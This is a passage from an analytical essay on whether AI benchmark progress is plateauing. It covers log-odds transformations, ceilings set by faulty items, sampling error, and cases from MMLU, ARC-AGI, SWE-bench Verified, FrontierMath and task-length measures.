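| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 53.9 | fine-tuned | 0.16 | 0.27 |
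| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 70.0 | few-shot | 0.85 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4 | few-shot | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 86.5 | chat prompt | 1.86 | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 88.7 | chat prompt | 2.06 | 2.64 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 92.3 | reasons before answering | 2.48 | 3.53 |

In a few-shot test, the prompt contains a few solved questions before the one the model has to answer. Fine-tuning means training the model further on similar questions before the test. In their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on other question-answering datasets and on MMLU's own practice questions, but tested GPT-3 few-shot. The fine-tuned GPT-3 score comes from the leaderboard they kept afterwards. Marcus probably plotted the fine-tuned score, since the reader's 54% came from his post.

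OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both tested with five solved examples. Thompson (2024), in *The Memo*, reported o1's score of 92.3% on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI announced the model. OpenAI (2024) dated its o1 system card 5 December. The yearly rates below use the December date unless otherwise noted.

A model's MMLU score depends on how it is tested. OpenAI's own tests gave GPT-4o 88.7% with one prompt and 87.2% with another. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) retested 25 models with nearly identical prompts and got scores up to 5.0 points away from the developers' figures. GPT-4, for example, scored 82.4% instead of the 86.4% OpenAI had reported.

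They also cite Google's Gemini Ultra, which scored 83.7% with five examples and 90.04% with a more elaborate method that had it write out its reasoning. The difference is 0.57 in log-odds, almost as large as the gain from GPT-4 to o1 (0.63).

### The flat year after GPT-4

From GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, the score rose by 0.1 points, or about 14 questions. The gain in log-odds is 0.009, or 0.013 with a ceiling of 95%. No change of scale can make so small a gain large while keeping the earlier gains near their usual size, so converting to log-odds did not refute Marcus at the time. The reader's odds also supported him, since they rose nearly fivefold from 54% to 85% but by less than a fifth from 85% to 87%.

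From the fine-tuned GPT-3 to GPT-4, log-odds rose by 0.61 a year. At that pace, a model released in April 2024 should have scored 92.5%. The projected score is 90.9% with a ceiling of 95%, and 90.3% with a ceiling of 93.5%. GPT-4 Turbo scored about four points below even the lowest of these, so Marcus was right that the ceiling did not explain the flat stretch.

Progress also looks slower in Mai and Liang's retests when the later model comes from another developer. With their prompts, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 82.4%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, scored 84.6%. That is a gain of about 0.22 a year in log-odds, roughly a third of the earlier pace. The comparison is not quite even, because Claude needed an extra instruction to answer with a single letter.

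Faulty questions, like ImageNet's faulty labels, could also have hidden an improvement. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 questions from every subject and compared models on all of these questions and on the sound ones alone. They report scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in five of the most error-prone subjects.

In four of these subjects (virology, logical fallacies, college chemistry and professional law), GPT-4 averaged 69% on all questions and GPT-4 Turbo 67%. With the faulty questions removed, they averaged 82% and 83%. This puts GPT-4 Turbo slightly ahead instead of slightly behind, but both differences could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

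The fifth subject, human sexuality, is unusable for this purpose. GPT-4's score there falls from 91% to 43% when the faulty questions are removed. That is possible only if at least 84 of the 100 questions were faulty, but virology, the subject with the most faulty questions, had only 57.

One reader raised a different objection, that GPT-4 Turbo was probably meant to be a fast version of GPT-4. If so, its score is weak evidence of what a larger or better-trained model could have achieved in April 2024. This objection concerns the choice of model and applies whichever scale is used.

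### How the ceiling decides the longer trend

OpenAI released GPT-4o a month after Marcus's post and o1 later the same year. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, so its gain was broad. With o1 as the endpoint, the question becomes whether progress was slower after GPT-4 than before it.

Measured in percentage points, progress had to slow. The score rose by 11.8 points a year from the fine-tuned GPT-3 to GPT-4, and another 21 months at that pace would have taken it to 107%, above the maximum of 100%. Over those 21 months it rose by 3.4 points a year.

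The pace fell from 0.61 to 0.37 a year in ordinary log-odds. This assumes that a perfect system would get 100%. If faulty questions limit it to a lower score C, one can instead use ln(p/(C − p)), which counts only the errors that a system could still correct. This formula equals the ordinary log-odds of p/C, the share of the attainable score that a system has reached.

With Marcus's suggested ceiling of 95%, the yearly gains are 0.70 from GPT-2 to the fine-tuned GPT-3, 0.74 from there to GPT-4 and 0.71 from GPT-4 to o1, so almost all of the slowdown disappears. GPT-4 got 13.6% of the questions wrong and o1 got 7.7% wrong, a 43% reduction. But if 5% of the questions cannot be answered correctly, the correctable errors fell from 8.6% to 2.7% of all questions, a 69% reduction.

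Progress after GPT-4 was slower than before if the assumed ceiling is above about 94.7%, and faster if it is below. Because o1 scores so close to the assumed ceiling, another half point would raise its pace from 0.71 to 0.83. Dating o1 to September instead of December would have nearly the same effect, raising its pace to 0.82.

The steady pace also depends on leaving out GPT-3.5, as Marcus did because he could not find a score for it. With OpenAI's score of 70.0% included, a 95% ceiling and Tunguz's release dates, the pace was 0.43 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, 1.28 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 0.71 from GPT-4 to o1. Progress therefore sped up and then slowed down, and averaging over the whole period from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had obscured this change. The slowdown after GPT-4 remains even if the ceiling is as low as 93%.

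Changing the test method can affect the result as much as changing the ceiling. Replacing GPT-4's reported score with Mai and Liang's 82.4% makes the pace in ordinary log-odds 0.50 before GPT-4 and 0.54 after it, so the slowdown disappears without any ceiling adjustment. But this substitution puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the other scores still come from the developers' preferred methods. A fair comparison would need scores for all the models under the same conditions.

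### The guessing floor and GPT-3's two scores

Early scores have a similar problem at the other end, because a system that knows nothing still gets 25% by guessing. Suppose a system knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score is then p = k + 0.25(1 − k), so the odds k/(1 − k) equal (p − 0.25)/(1 − p). By this estimate, GPT-2 knew about 10% of the answers and GPT-4 about 82%.

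Adding a ceiling C changes the adjusted log-odds to ln((p − 0.25)/(C − p)). This is undefined for any score at or below the 25% floor, such as the 24.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. The formula also assumes that a model guesses blindly on questions it cannot answer, but a model that can rule out one or two options will do better than 25% on them.

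The table shows the yearly gains for each combination of ceiling, floor and GPT-3 score.

| Scale | GPT-3 score used | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | fine-tuned | 16.3 | 11.8 | 3.4 |
| Percentage points | few-shot | 8.7 | 15.4 | 3.4 |
| Log-odds | fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Log-odds | few-shot | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Log-odds, 95% ceiling | fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
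| Log-odds, 95% ceiling | few-shot | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Log-odds, 25% floor | fine-tuned | 1.32 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Log-odds, 25% floor | few-shot | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Log-odds, both limits | fine-tuned | 1.35 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Log-odds, both limits | few-shot | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.72 |

Progress slows after GPT-4 in every row, but the slowdown is too small to matter in the row with a 95% ceiling, no floor and the fine-tuned GPT-3 score. Using the few-shot score instead makes the slowdown large enough to matter, because GPT-3 then starts lower and the rise to GPT-4 is steeper. Adding a floor does too, but the slowdown is milder, with the pace falling from 0.84 to 0.72.

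For the earlier period, the verdict depends more on which GPT-3 score is used than on the scale. With the few-shot score, progress sped up between GPT-2 and GPT-4 in every row. With the fine-tuned score, it slowed in percentage points and in ordinary log-odds, slowed sharply when the guessing floor is removed, and sped up slightly when only the 95% ceiling is applied.

GPT-2's score comes from a fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuned GPT-3 score is the closer match for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. For the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the few-shot GPT-3 score is closer, because GPT-4's score comes from a few-shot test of the base model (the version before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions).

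If analysts use the matching score for each step, progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 slowed slightly in percentage points, from 16.3 to 15.4 a year, but sped up in log-odds, from 0.67 to 0.76. Removing the guessing floor eliminates this reversal, because progress in log-odds then also slows, from 1.32 to 0.94. After GPT-4, the matched comparison shows a slowdown from 0.89 to 0.71, even with the 95% ceiling.

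There is also a case for using the fine-tuned score in both steps. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computing. When they fine-tuned every model on the same set of roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, the difference shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

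They concluded that the newer models mostly had more practice with this kind of task. If GPT-4 had similar practice during its original training, comparing it with a few-shot GPT-3 would count some of that practice as progress. However, their models had at most 70 billion parameters and did not include GPT-3 or GPT-4. GPT-4 also came out before their cutoff date, and how much practice it had is unknown.

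### Where the real ceiling lies

Gema and colleagues provide the best evidence on MMLU's ceiling. Fourteen experts checked 5,700 questions to build a corrected subset called MMLU-Redux. They looked for unclear questions or options, questions with no correct answer or more than one, and wrong official answers. Many faults came from careless copying, such as when the last line of a multi-line question became the first option. After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

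The ceiling should be higher than 93.5%, the share of questions that are sound, because a system can match the official answer to a faulty question. A system that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the faulty ones would get 95.1%, almost exactly the ceiling that Marcus suggested. With a ceiling of 93.5%, progress after GPT-4 accelerated, from 0.79 to 1.06 a year with the fine-tuned GPT-3 score and from 0.95 to 1.06 with the few-shot score.

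If guessing explains that extra 1.6 points, it also explains part of the early scores, so the 25% floor should be removed as well. With both adjustments, the pace falls from 0.84 per year before GPT-4 to 0.70 per year after it. The near-steady pace of 0.7 therefore comes from correcting only one end of the scale.

Models may match the official answers to faulty questions even more often than guessing would. In virology, where 57 of the 100 checked questions were faulty, GPT-4 got 60% right overall and 86% on the sound questions, so it must have matched the official answer on about 23 of the 57 faulty ones, or 40%. The same calculation gives 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 30% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. On ImageNet, EVA-02 reproduced about a third of the wrong labels.

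If these shares held across all subjects, the ceiling would be between 95.5% and 96.1%. With a ceiling of 96%, the pace falls from 0.71 to 0.59 a year using the fine-tuned GPT-3 score, and from 0.86 to 0.59 using the few-shot score. Virology is an extreme subject, though, and its faults may not be typical. A more accurate model might also match fewer of the wrong answers in the answer key because it would choose the right ones.

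Memorisation would raise the ceiling further, to 100% for a model that had memorised the answer key. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They considered this possible evidence that the models had seen these questions in training.

The most plausible reading is that progress slowed mildly after GPT-4, much less than it appears to in percentage points. Progress would have accelerated only if the ceiling were below about 94.7% with the fine-tuned GPT-3 score, or below 93.9% with the few-shot score. A system could score higher than either ceiling by guessing on the faulty questions.

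### What later models scored on Connections

Marcus's second chart avoids most of these difficulties, because the scores are low and guessing hardly helps. Its data came from Lech Mazur's *NYT Connections LLM Benchmark*, which gives each model the puzzles with three different prompts, in upper and lower case. In Mazur's first results, on 267 puzzles, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.2% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0%.

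The flat stretch continued for several months. On a larger set of 436 puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 28.3%, while two later versions of GPT-4o scored 26.5% and 27.9%. GPT-4o had scored two points higher than GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU but no higher on these puzzles, where there was still room for improvement. Stony Brook University's *Study Finds NYT Connections Game Defeats Best AI Models* (2024) reports that in a separate study the best model fully solved only 18% of more than 400 games, and that both novice and expert players did better.

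In September 2024, five months after Marcus's post, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. It scored 87.1% on the 436 puzzles, close to the 90% that Marcus had estimated for bright people. Its lead over GPT-4 Turbo was 59 points, or 2.84 in log-odds. That was larger on both scales than the rise from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo on the smaller set, which was 27 points, or 2.33 in log-odds.

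Leaked answers are unlikely to explain all of this. Mazur also tested models on only the 100 newest puzzles, whose solutions were less likely to be in the training data. A later model in the same series, o1-pro, scored 81.5% on an extended version of these puzzles.

Marcus's measurements were sound, but models soon got past the plateau he thought might be approaching, even on the test he had chosen for its headroom. A narrower claim, that the methods behind GPT-4 were reaching a plateau, is better supported. OpenAI trained the o1 models with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering, so their scores do not show that the earlier methods would have got past the plateau on their own, and GPT-4o had not done so on Connections.

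## Testing plateau claims on nearly solved benchmarks

The verdict on MMLU depended on the assumed ceiling and the test method. Chance hardly mattered, because the test has about 14,000 questions. Many of the tests researchers now quote are far smaller. Once the best systems get all but a handful of items right, one or two answers can decide whether progress seems to slow, and converting the scores to log-odds magnifies the effect of each answer. This is a problem both for people who infer a plateau from a flattening curve and for people who use log-odds to argue that there is none.

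### Sampling error in log-odds

Suppose a system would get a share p of all questions of some kind right, and a test contains n of them. The measured score then varies from one set of questions to another with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying this by the slope of the log-odds curve, 1/(p(1 − p)), gives the standard error in log-odds:

1/√(n·p·(1 − p))

As a score rises above 50%, its standard error shrinks in percentage points but grows in log-odds. On a test of 198 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.6 points, or 0.14 in log-odds, while a score of 97% has a standard error of 1.2 points, or 0.42 in log-odds. The standard error in log-odds is 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the proportion answered correctly. Near the top, n·p·(1 − p) is roughly the number of wrong answers, so the standard error in log-odds is roughly one divided by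 the square root of that number.

GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. A system at 95% gets about ten of them wrong, and a system at 97% about six. The gap between them is 0.53 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.53, or 2.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The gap is therefore about one standard error on either scale, and the test would need about 800 questions to bring it to two. On MMLU, the standard error at 92% is about 0.03 in log-odds, and the gain of 0.63 from GPT-4 to o1 is about 16 times the standard error of that gain.

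The calculation for GPQA treats the two scores as separate samples. In practice both systems answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so counting only the questions on which they disagree gives a more precise comparison. In the most favourable case, the better system gets four questions right that the other missed, and misses none that the other got right. But if two equally good systems disagreed on four questions, one of them would get all four right one time in eight.

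Acceleration is harder to measure than the gap between two scores because it depends on three scores, and the middle one counts twice. If the scores are evenly spaced in time and have standard errors s₁, s₂ and s₃, the change in the gain from the first interval to the second has a standard error of √(s₁² + 4s₂² + s₃²). If the three errors are equal, that is 2.4 times the error of a single score.

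Someone who cares only about those 198 questions can ignore this kind of error, though not the variation between repeated runs. But claims about AI progress are nearly always about more than the questions on one test.

### The ARC-AGI-2 record

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, reports leading scores only on puzzles it does not publish. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the set for testing commercial models has 120 tasks.

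The record was 84.6% in February 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several later records, the last three set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 tasks, since each corresponds to a whole or half number of tasks. The table leaves out the 89.2% that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored on 9 June, and it assumes a mid-February date for the first score.

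| Date (2026) | Score, % | Tasks solved | Log-odds | Points gained per month | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 84.6 | 101.5 | 1.70 | | |
| 9 July | 92.5 | 111 | 2.51 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 2 September | 95.0 | 114 | 2.94 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| 17 November | 95.8 | 115 | 3.14 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

Up to September, progress slowed slightly in points but sped up in log-odds, so the change of scale reverses the verdict. Including Claude Fable 5 would remove this reversal, because the gain from June to July would then be 3.3 points, or 0.40 in log-odds, and the pace up to September would be slower than that on both scales.

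Even without Claude Fable 5, the reversal depends on a single task. GPT-6 needed to solve 114.6 tasks to match the earlier pace in points, but only 113.3 to match it in log-odds. It solved 114, so progress slowed in points and sped up in log-odds. With 115 tasks, progress would have sped up on both scales, and with 113 it would have slowed on both. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released later the same month, solved 113 tasks (94.2%).

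The standard errors lead to the same conclusion. The pace rose by 0.07 a month in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.36 if the three scores are separate samples. A test would need roughly 13,000 tasks to detect a change that small at two standard errors. Accounting for the shared puzzles does not make the result statistically significant. GPT-6 solved three more tasks than GPT-5.6. Even if it also solved every task GPT-5.6 had solved, two equally good models that differed on three tasks would have all three go to the same model one time in four.

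From February to September the record rose by 12.5 tasks, which is about 2.5 standard errors even without allowing for the shared puzzles, so the progress is real. But these scores cannot show whether the pace changed.

The same caution applies to the November slowdown, which appears on both scales. GPT-6.2 solved one more task than GPT-6. Had it solved three more, the earlier pace in log-odds would have continued. A 95% interval for GPT-6's score, about 89.5% to 97.7%, includes both the July and the November records. A technical fault could also matter, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts a task as failed if the model did not produce a full output, and GPT-6 failed only six tasks.

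Faulty puzzles are a less likely explanation for the flattening. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that every ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two members of the public, so the ceiling should be at or near 100%. On the older ARC-AGI-1, however, ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored exactly 98.5% between June and November 2026, and ARC Prize lists no model above that. They probably all fail on the same item or two. Whether those items are faulty or just very hard, a flat record at 98.5% is no evidence about the pace of progress.

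### Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each based on a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. To solve a problem, the system must change the project's code so that it passes a set of tests the system has not seen. OpenAI assembled the 500 in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, many of which were unfair or badly described.

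OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) starts from an apparent plateau. After large early gains, the highest score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the problems.

The audit covered 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the problems (59.4%) to have serious faults. In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution might not have. For example, one test imported a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description omitted.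 The other seven had assorted faults.

The 59.4% share applies only to problems that o3 often failed, so it would be wrong to extend it to all 500. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole test. If no system could pass them and a perfect system would pass all the others, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% would have been within three points of it.

As with MMLU, the assumed ceiling strongly affects the result. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rates the test as flawed but repeats an earlier estimate that only 5–10% of the problems contain errors, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. The table applies the ceiling formula from the MMLU case to the same six-month gain under each assumed ceiling.

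| Assumed ceiling, % | Gain from 74.9% to 80.9%, in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 |
| 95 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 0.58 |
| 83.6 | 1.25 |

OpenAI's own results probably rule out the lowest ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had classed as almost impossible. These were likely among the 82 faulty tasks. If so, a system can pass at least 38% of the faulty tasks, and the ceiling is at least 89.8%. The 38% figure is close to the proportions found for wrong ImageNet labels and for MMLU's faulty virology questions.

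A system can therefore score above 83.6% only by passing faulty problems. A score of 90% requires passing at least 32 of the 82, and a score of 95% at least 57. A system could pass a faulty problem in two ways.

A model may pass a problem because it remembers it from training. One problem's tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and said it was added around version 4.1 of Django, the software involved. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem on the test. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. This shows that the models had seen parts of the test in training, but not how many problems they passed because of it.

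The other explanation is that a "faulty" problem is not necessarily impossible. A test that rejects many correct solutions still accepts some. OpenAI concedes that a model might guess to create a function such as "get_annotation", and a programmer who follows a project's naming habits might do the same. The audit's wording is "extremely difficult or impossible", and only the impossible problems lower the highest possible score.

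The total score cannot distinguish between these explanations. A first test could compare pass rates on the faulty problems that require an unguessable name with pass rates on those that require a conventional one. Memorization is also the more serious problem for measuring pace, because it can raise scores on sound problems too, so dropping the faulty ones would not remove its effect.

OpenAI looked for tests that fail good solutions, but some tests also pass bad ones. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed solutions that had passed the automatic tests and judged that they would have rejected many of them. An analyst who corrects only for wrongly rejected solutions will overstate how close systems are to solving the benchmark.

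Changes in how a benchmark is run can also create a false speedup. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models work on the problems and raised their token limits, and scores improved significantly. Epoch AI retested key models and now shows only the newer results by default. Anyone who joined the old series to the new one would mistake the gains from that upgrade for progress by the models.

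A replacement benchmark can also have flawed tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified. NeuronFeed's news summary, *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, reports that the company later found serious faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

FrontierMath has also been corrected. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a revised version that fixed errors in 42% of the problems and cut the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43, so scores from the two versions do not belong in one series. A wrong answer key matters more here than on a multiple-choice test, because a system has almost no chance of matching a wrong answer by luck.

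Yet faulty items distort gains much less when scores are low. In Epoch AI's tests on the uncorrected FrontierMath, o3 scored 10% in April 2025 and GPT-5 scored 27% in August, a gain of 1.20 in log-odds. In the extreme case where all of those errors made their problems unsolvable, the highest possible score would have been 58%. Measured against that ceiling, the gain would have been 1.43, about a fifth larger. On SWE-bench Verified, the lowest ceiling considered more than tripled the gain.

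### Whether GPT-5 marked a plateau

That is one reason to move from a nearly solved test to one where scores still have room to rise. The argument over GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, shows how much the verdict then depends on the choice of test and starting point.

*Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a magazine article published the same day, called a shift "from giant leaps to incremental gains" a defining feature of the industry. GPT-5 had taken longer than many expected, and OpenAI had made a series of smaller releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

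In *GPT-5*, Wildeford gave more specific reasons for calling the new model a small step. It was about level with Google's and xAI's models on GPQA and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on either ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2. Its lead on a test of research skills was within the margin of error. It beat earlier models on FrontierMath, but only in line with the existing trend.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argued that expectations had shaped claims of a plateau. It noted that GPT-3.5 had been useful as a proof of concept but little else, whereas companies such as Duolingo and Stripe built GPT-4 into their products. A step that makes a system useful can easily seem bigger than a later step of the same size.

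Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 instead of with its immediate rivals, and found a dramatic gain, as there had been from GPT-3 to GPT-4. No ordinary test could cover all three models, because the tests on which GPT-3 scored well above zero were nearly solved before GPT-5 came out. On MMLU, for example, o3 had already reached 93%. Epoch AI therefore used different tests for the two periods, choosing ones on which the earlier model had scored poorly and that people in the field often cited at the time.

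This choice leaves scores plenty of room to rise in both periods, but it also makes large gains likely in both. Gains of 60 points on two different tests are not evidence of equal progress, even if both are converted to log-odds. Epoch AI calls the method naive and acknowledges that percentage points can understate gains near the top of a test.

The starting score matters too. For Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, Epoch AI had no result for the original GPT-4 and used GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. Epoch AI's table of scores lists the original GPT-4 at 1%, GPT-4 Turbo at 7% and GPT-5 at 91%. Starting from the original model instead of Turbo raises the gain only slightly in percentage points, from 84 to 90, but raises it from 4.9 to 6.9 in log-odds. Rounding alone makes the log-odds of the 1% score uncertain by about half a unit either way.

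One measure, METR's time horizon, did span all three models. According to Epoch AI, it rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second increase was smaller, but it also took less time, about 29 months compared with about 33. The horizon therefore doubled at nearly the same pace in both periods, every 6.4 months in the first and every 6.2 months in the second.

The two sides were mostly answering different questions. GPT-5 was a modest advance on models a few months old and a very large one on GPT-4. Neither comparison tests for a slowdown just before GPT-5, because that requires the record scores set between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's data include these for two benchmarks. The relevant release dates are December 2024 for o1, April 2025 for o3 and o4-mini, and August 2025 for GPT-5.

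| Test | Record scores, % | Points gained per month | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | 73, 84, 91 | 2.8, then 1.9 | 0.17, then 0.18 |
| FrontierMath | 9, 19, 27 | 2.5, then 2.2 | 0.22, then 0.12 |

On Mock AIME, as is common on nearly solved tests, progress slows in percentage points but is steady in log-odds. FrontierMath had far more headroom, and its slowdown is sharper in log-odds because the conversion lowers the measured acceleration when scores are below 50%. Someone could therefore use log-odds to rebut the plateau claim on Mock AIME but not on FrontierMath.

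However, the FrontierMath slowdown is weak evidence. With about 300 problems, the change in pace, measured in log-odds, is only about one standard error. The slowdown also depends on which o4-mini score is used. The record 19% came from a run with a medium amount of reasoning, and the model scored 17% with more reasoning. If the last step starts from 17%, the pace in percentage points rises from 2.0 to 2.7 a month instead of falling, and the slowdown in log-odds is much milder.

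A record score is always the best of several models and settings, so it tends to include some good luck. A lucky record makes the step before it look larger and the step after it look smaller, so progress appears to plateau.

### Results from 2026

Later results count against a lasting plateau. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, so the trend continued after GPT-5. Whether the rise looks steady depends on the index's scale. On ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5 had failed to beat Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% eleven months later.

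Models initially scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, while GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8%. On ARC-AGI-2, which was nearly solved, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 were only 2.5 tasks apart, with GPT-5.6 slightly ahead. Those close scores had hidden a large difference between the two models, at least on interactive puzzles.

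It is unclear how far that difference extends. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less than on ARC-AGI-3 and was statistically tied with two other models. A large gain from a low starting score may therefore partly reflect preparation for the test.

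By September, ARC-AGI-3 had almost no room left for higher scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 scored 62.7% with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare developers, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Only the lower score can fairly be compared with Opus 5's 30.2%. Using the higher one would more than double the apparent gain, from 32.5 points to 69.7.

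The log-odds formulas do not strictly apply to ARC-AGI-3 scores, because the scores reflect how many actions a system needs to solve each game, not just the share of correct answers. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. The record on ARC-AGI-3 will therefore stay flat whether or not later systems improve.

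## Converting between accuracy and length of task

A system that gets 99% of short items right can gain at most one more percentage point on a test of such items, but it will fail nearly two times in three if it has to do a hundred of them in a row without a mistake. Researchers can therefore report the same reliability as the percentage of short tasks a system gets right or as the length of task it can complete. Which measure they choose often determines whether progress appears to be slowing or accelerating.

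Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of earlier steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ. Setting this to 50% and solving for n gives ln 0.5/ln p, the number of steps at which half of all runs succeed.

| Accuracy per step, % | Success on ten steps, % | Steps that half of all runs survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 1 |
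| 60 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 70 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 80 | 11 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 35 | 6.6 |
| 95 | 60 | 13.5 |
| 99 | 90 | 69 |
| 99.5 | 95 | 138 |
| 99.9 | 99 | 693 |

If a system's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.9%, the gains shrink from 0.5 to 0.4 percentage points, but the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success grows by 69 and then by about 555. Conversely, if that number doubles every year, from 69 to 138 and then 276, accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5% and then 99.75%, so the steady doubling looks like a slowdown when measured by accuracy.

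At high accuracy, the number of steps is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it is proportional to the reciprocal of the error rate. The reciprocal was the only scale on which ImageNet's top-1 record appeared to accelerate after 2015. The logarithm of the number of steps is minus log error plus a constant, so plotting length of task on a logarithmic axis is equivalent to plotting log error, as long as the formula holds.

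Requiring 80% success instead of 50% divides every task length by 3.1. Under the formula, this only changes the unit, so it cannot affect the verdict on whether progress is accelerating.

### How far models get in practice

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. It points out that each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in per-step accuracy than the last. To go from one step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, a system's per-step accuracy must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%.

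They then measured how many steps models can carry out when the task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The models, from the Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion) families, had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

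All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of error-free runs fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, and reaching 50% in 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of only 95.5% per turn. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although their first-step scores were almost the same. With at most four sizes per family, Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a law relating model size to the number of turns.

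Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free record, so the length of the text explained part of the decline. It fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long, error-free records almost perfectly but were still sensitive to inserted errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering stayed about as accurate even when every earlier total was wrong.

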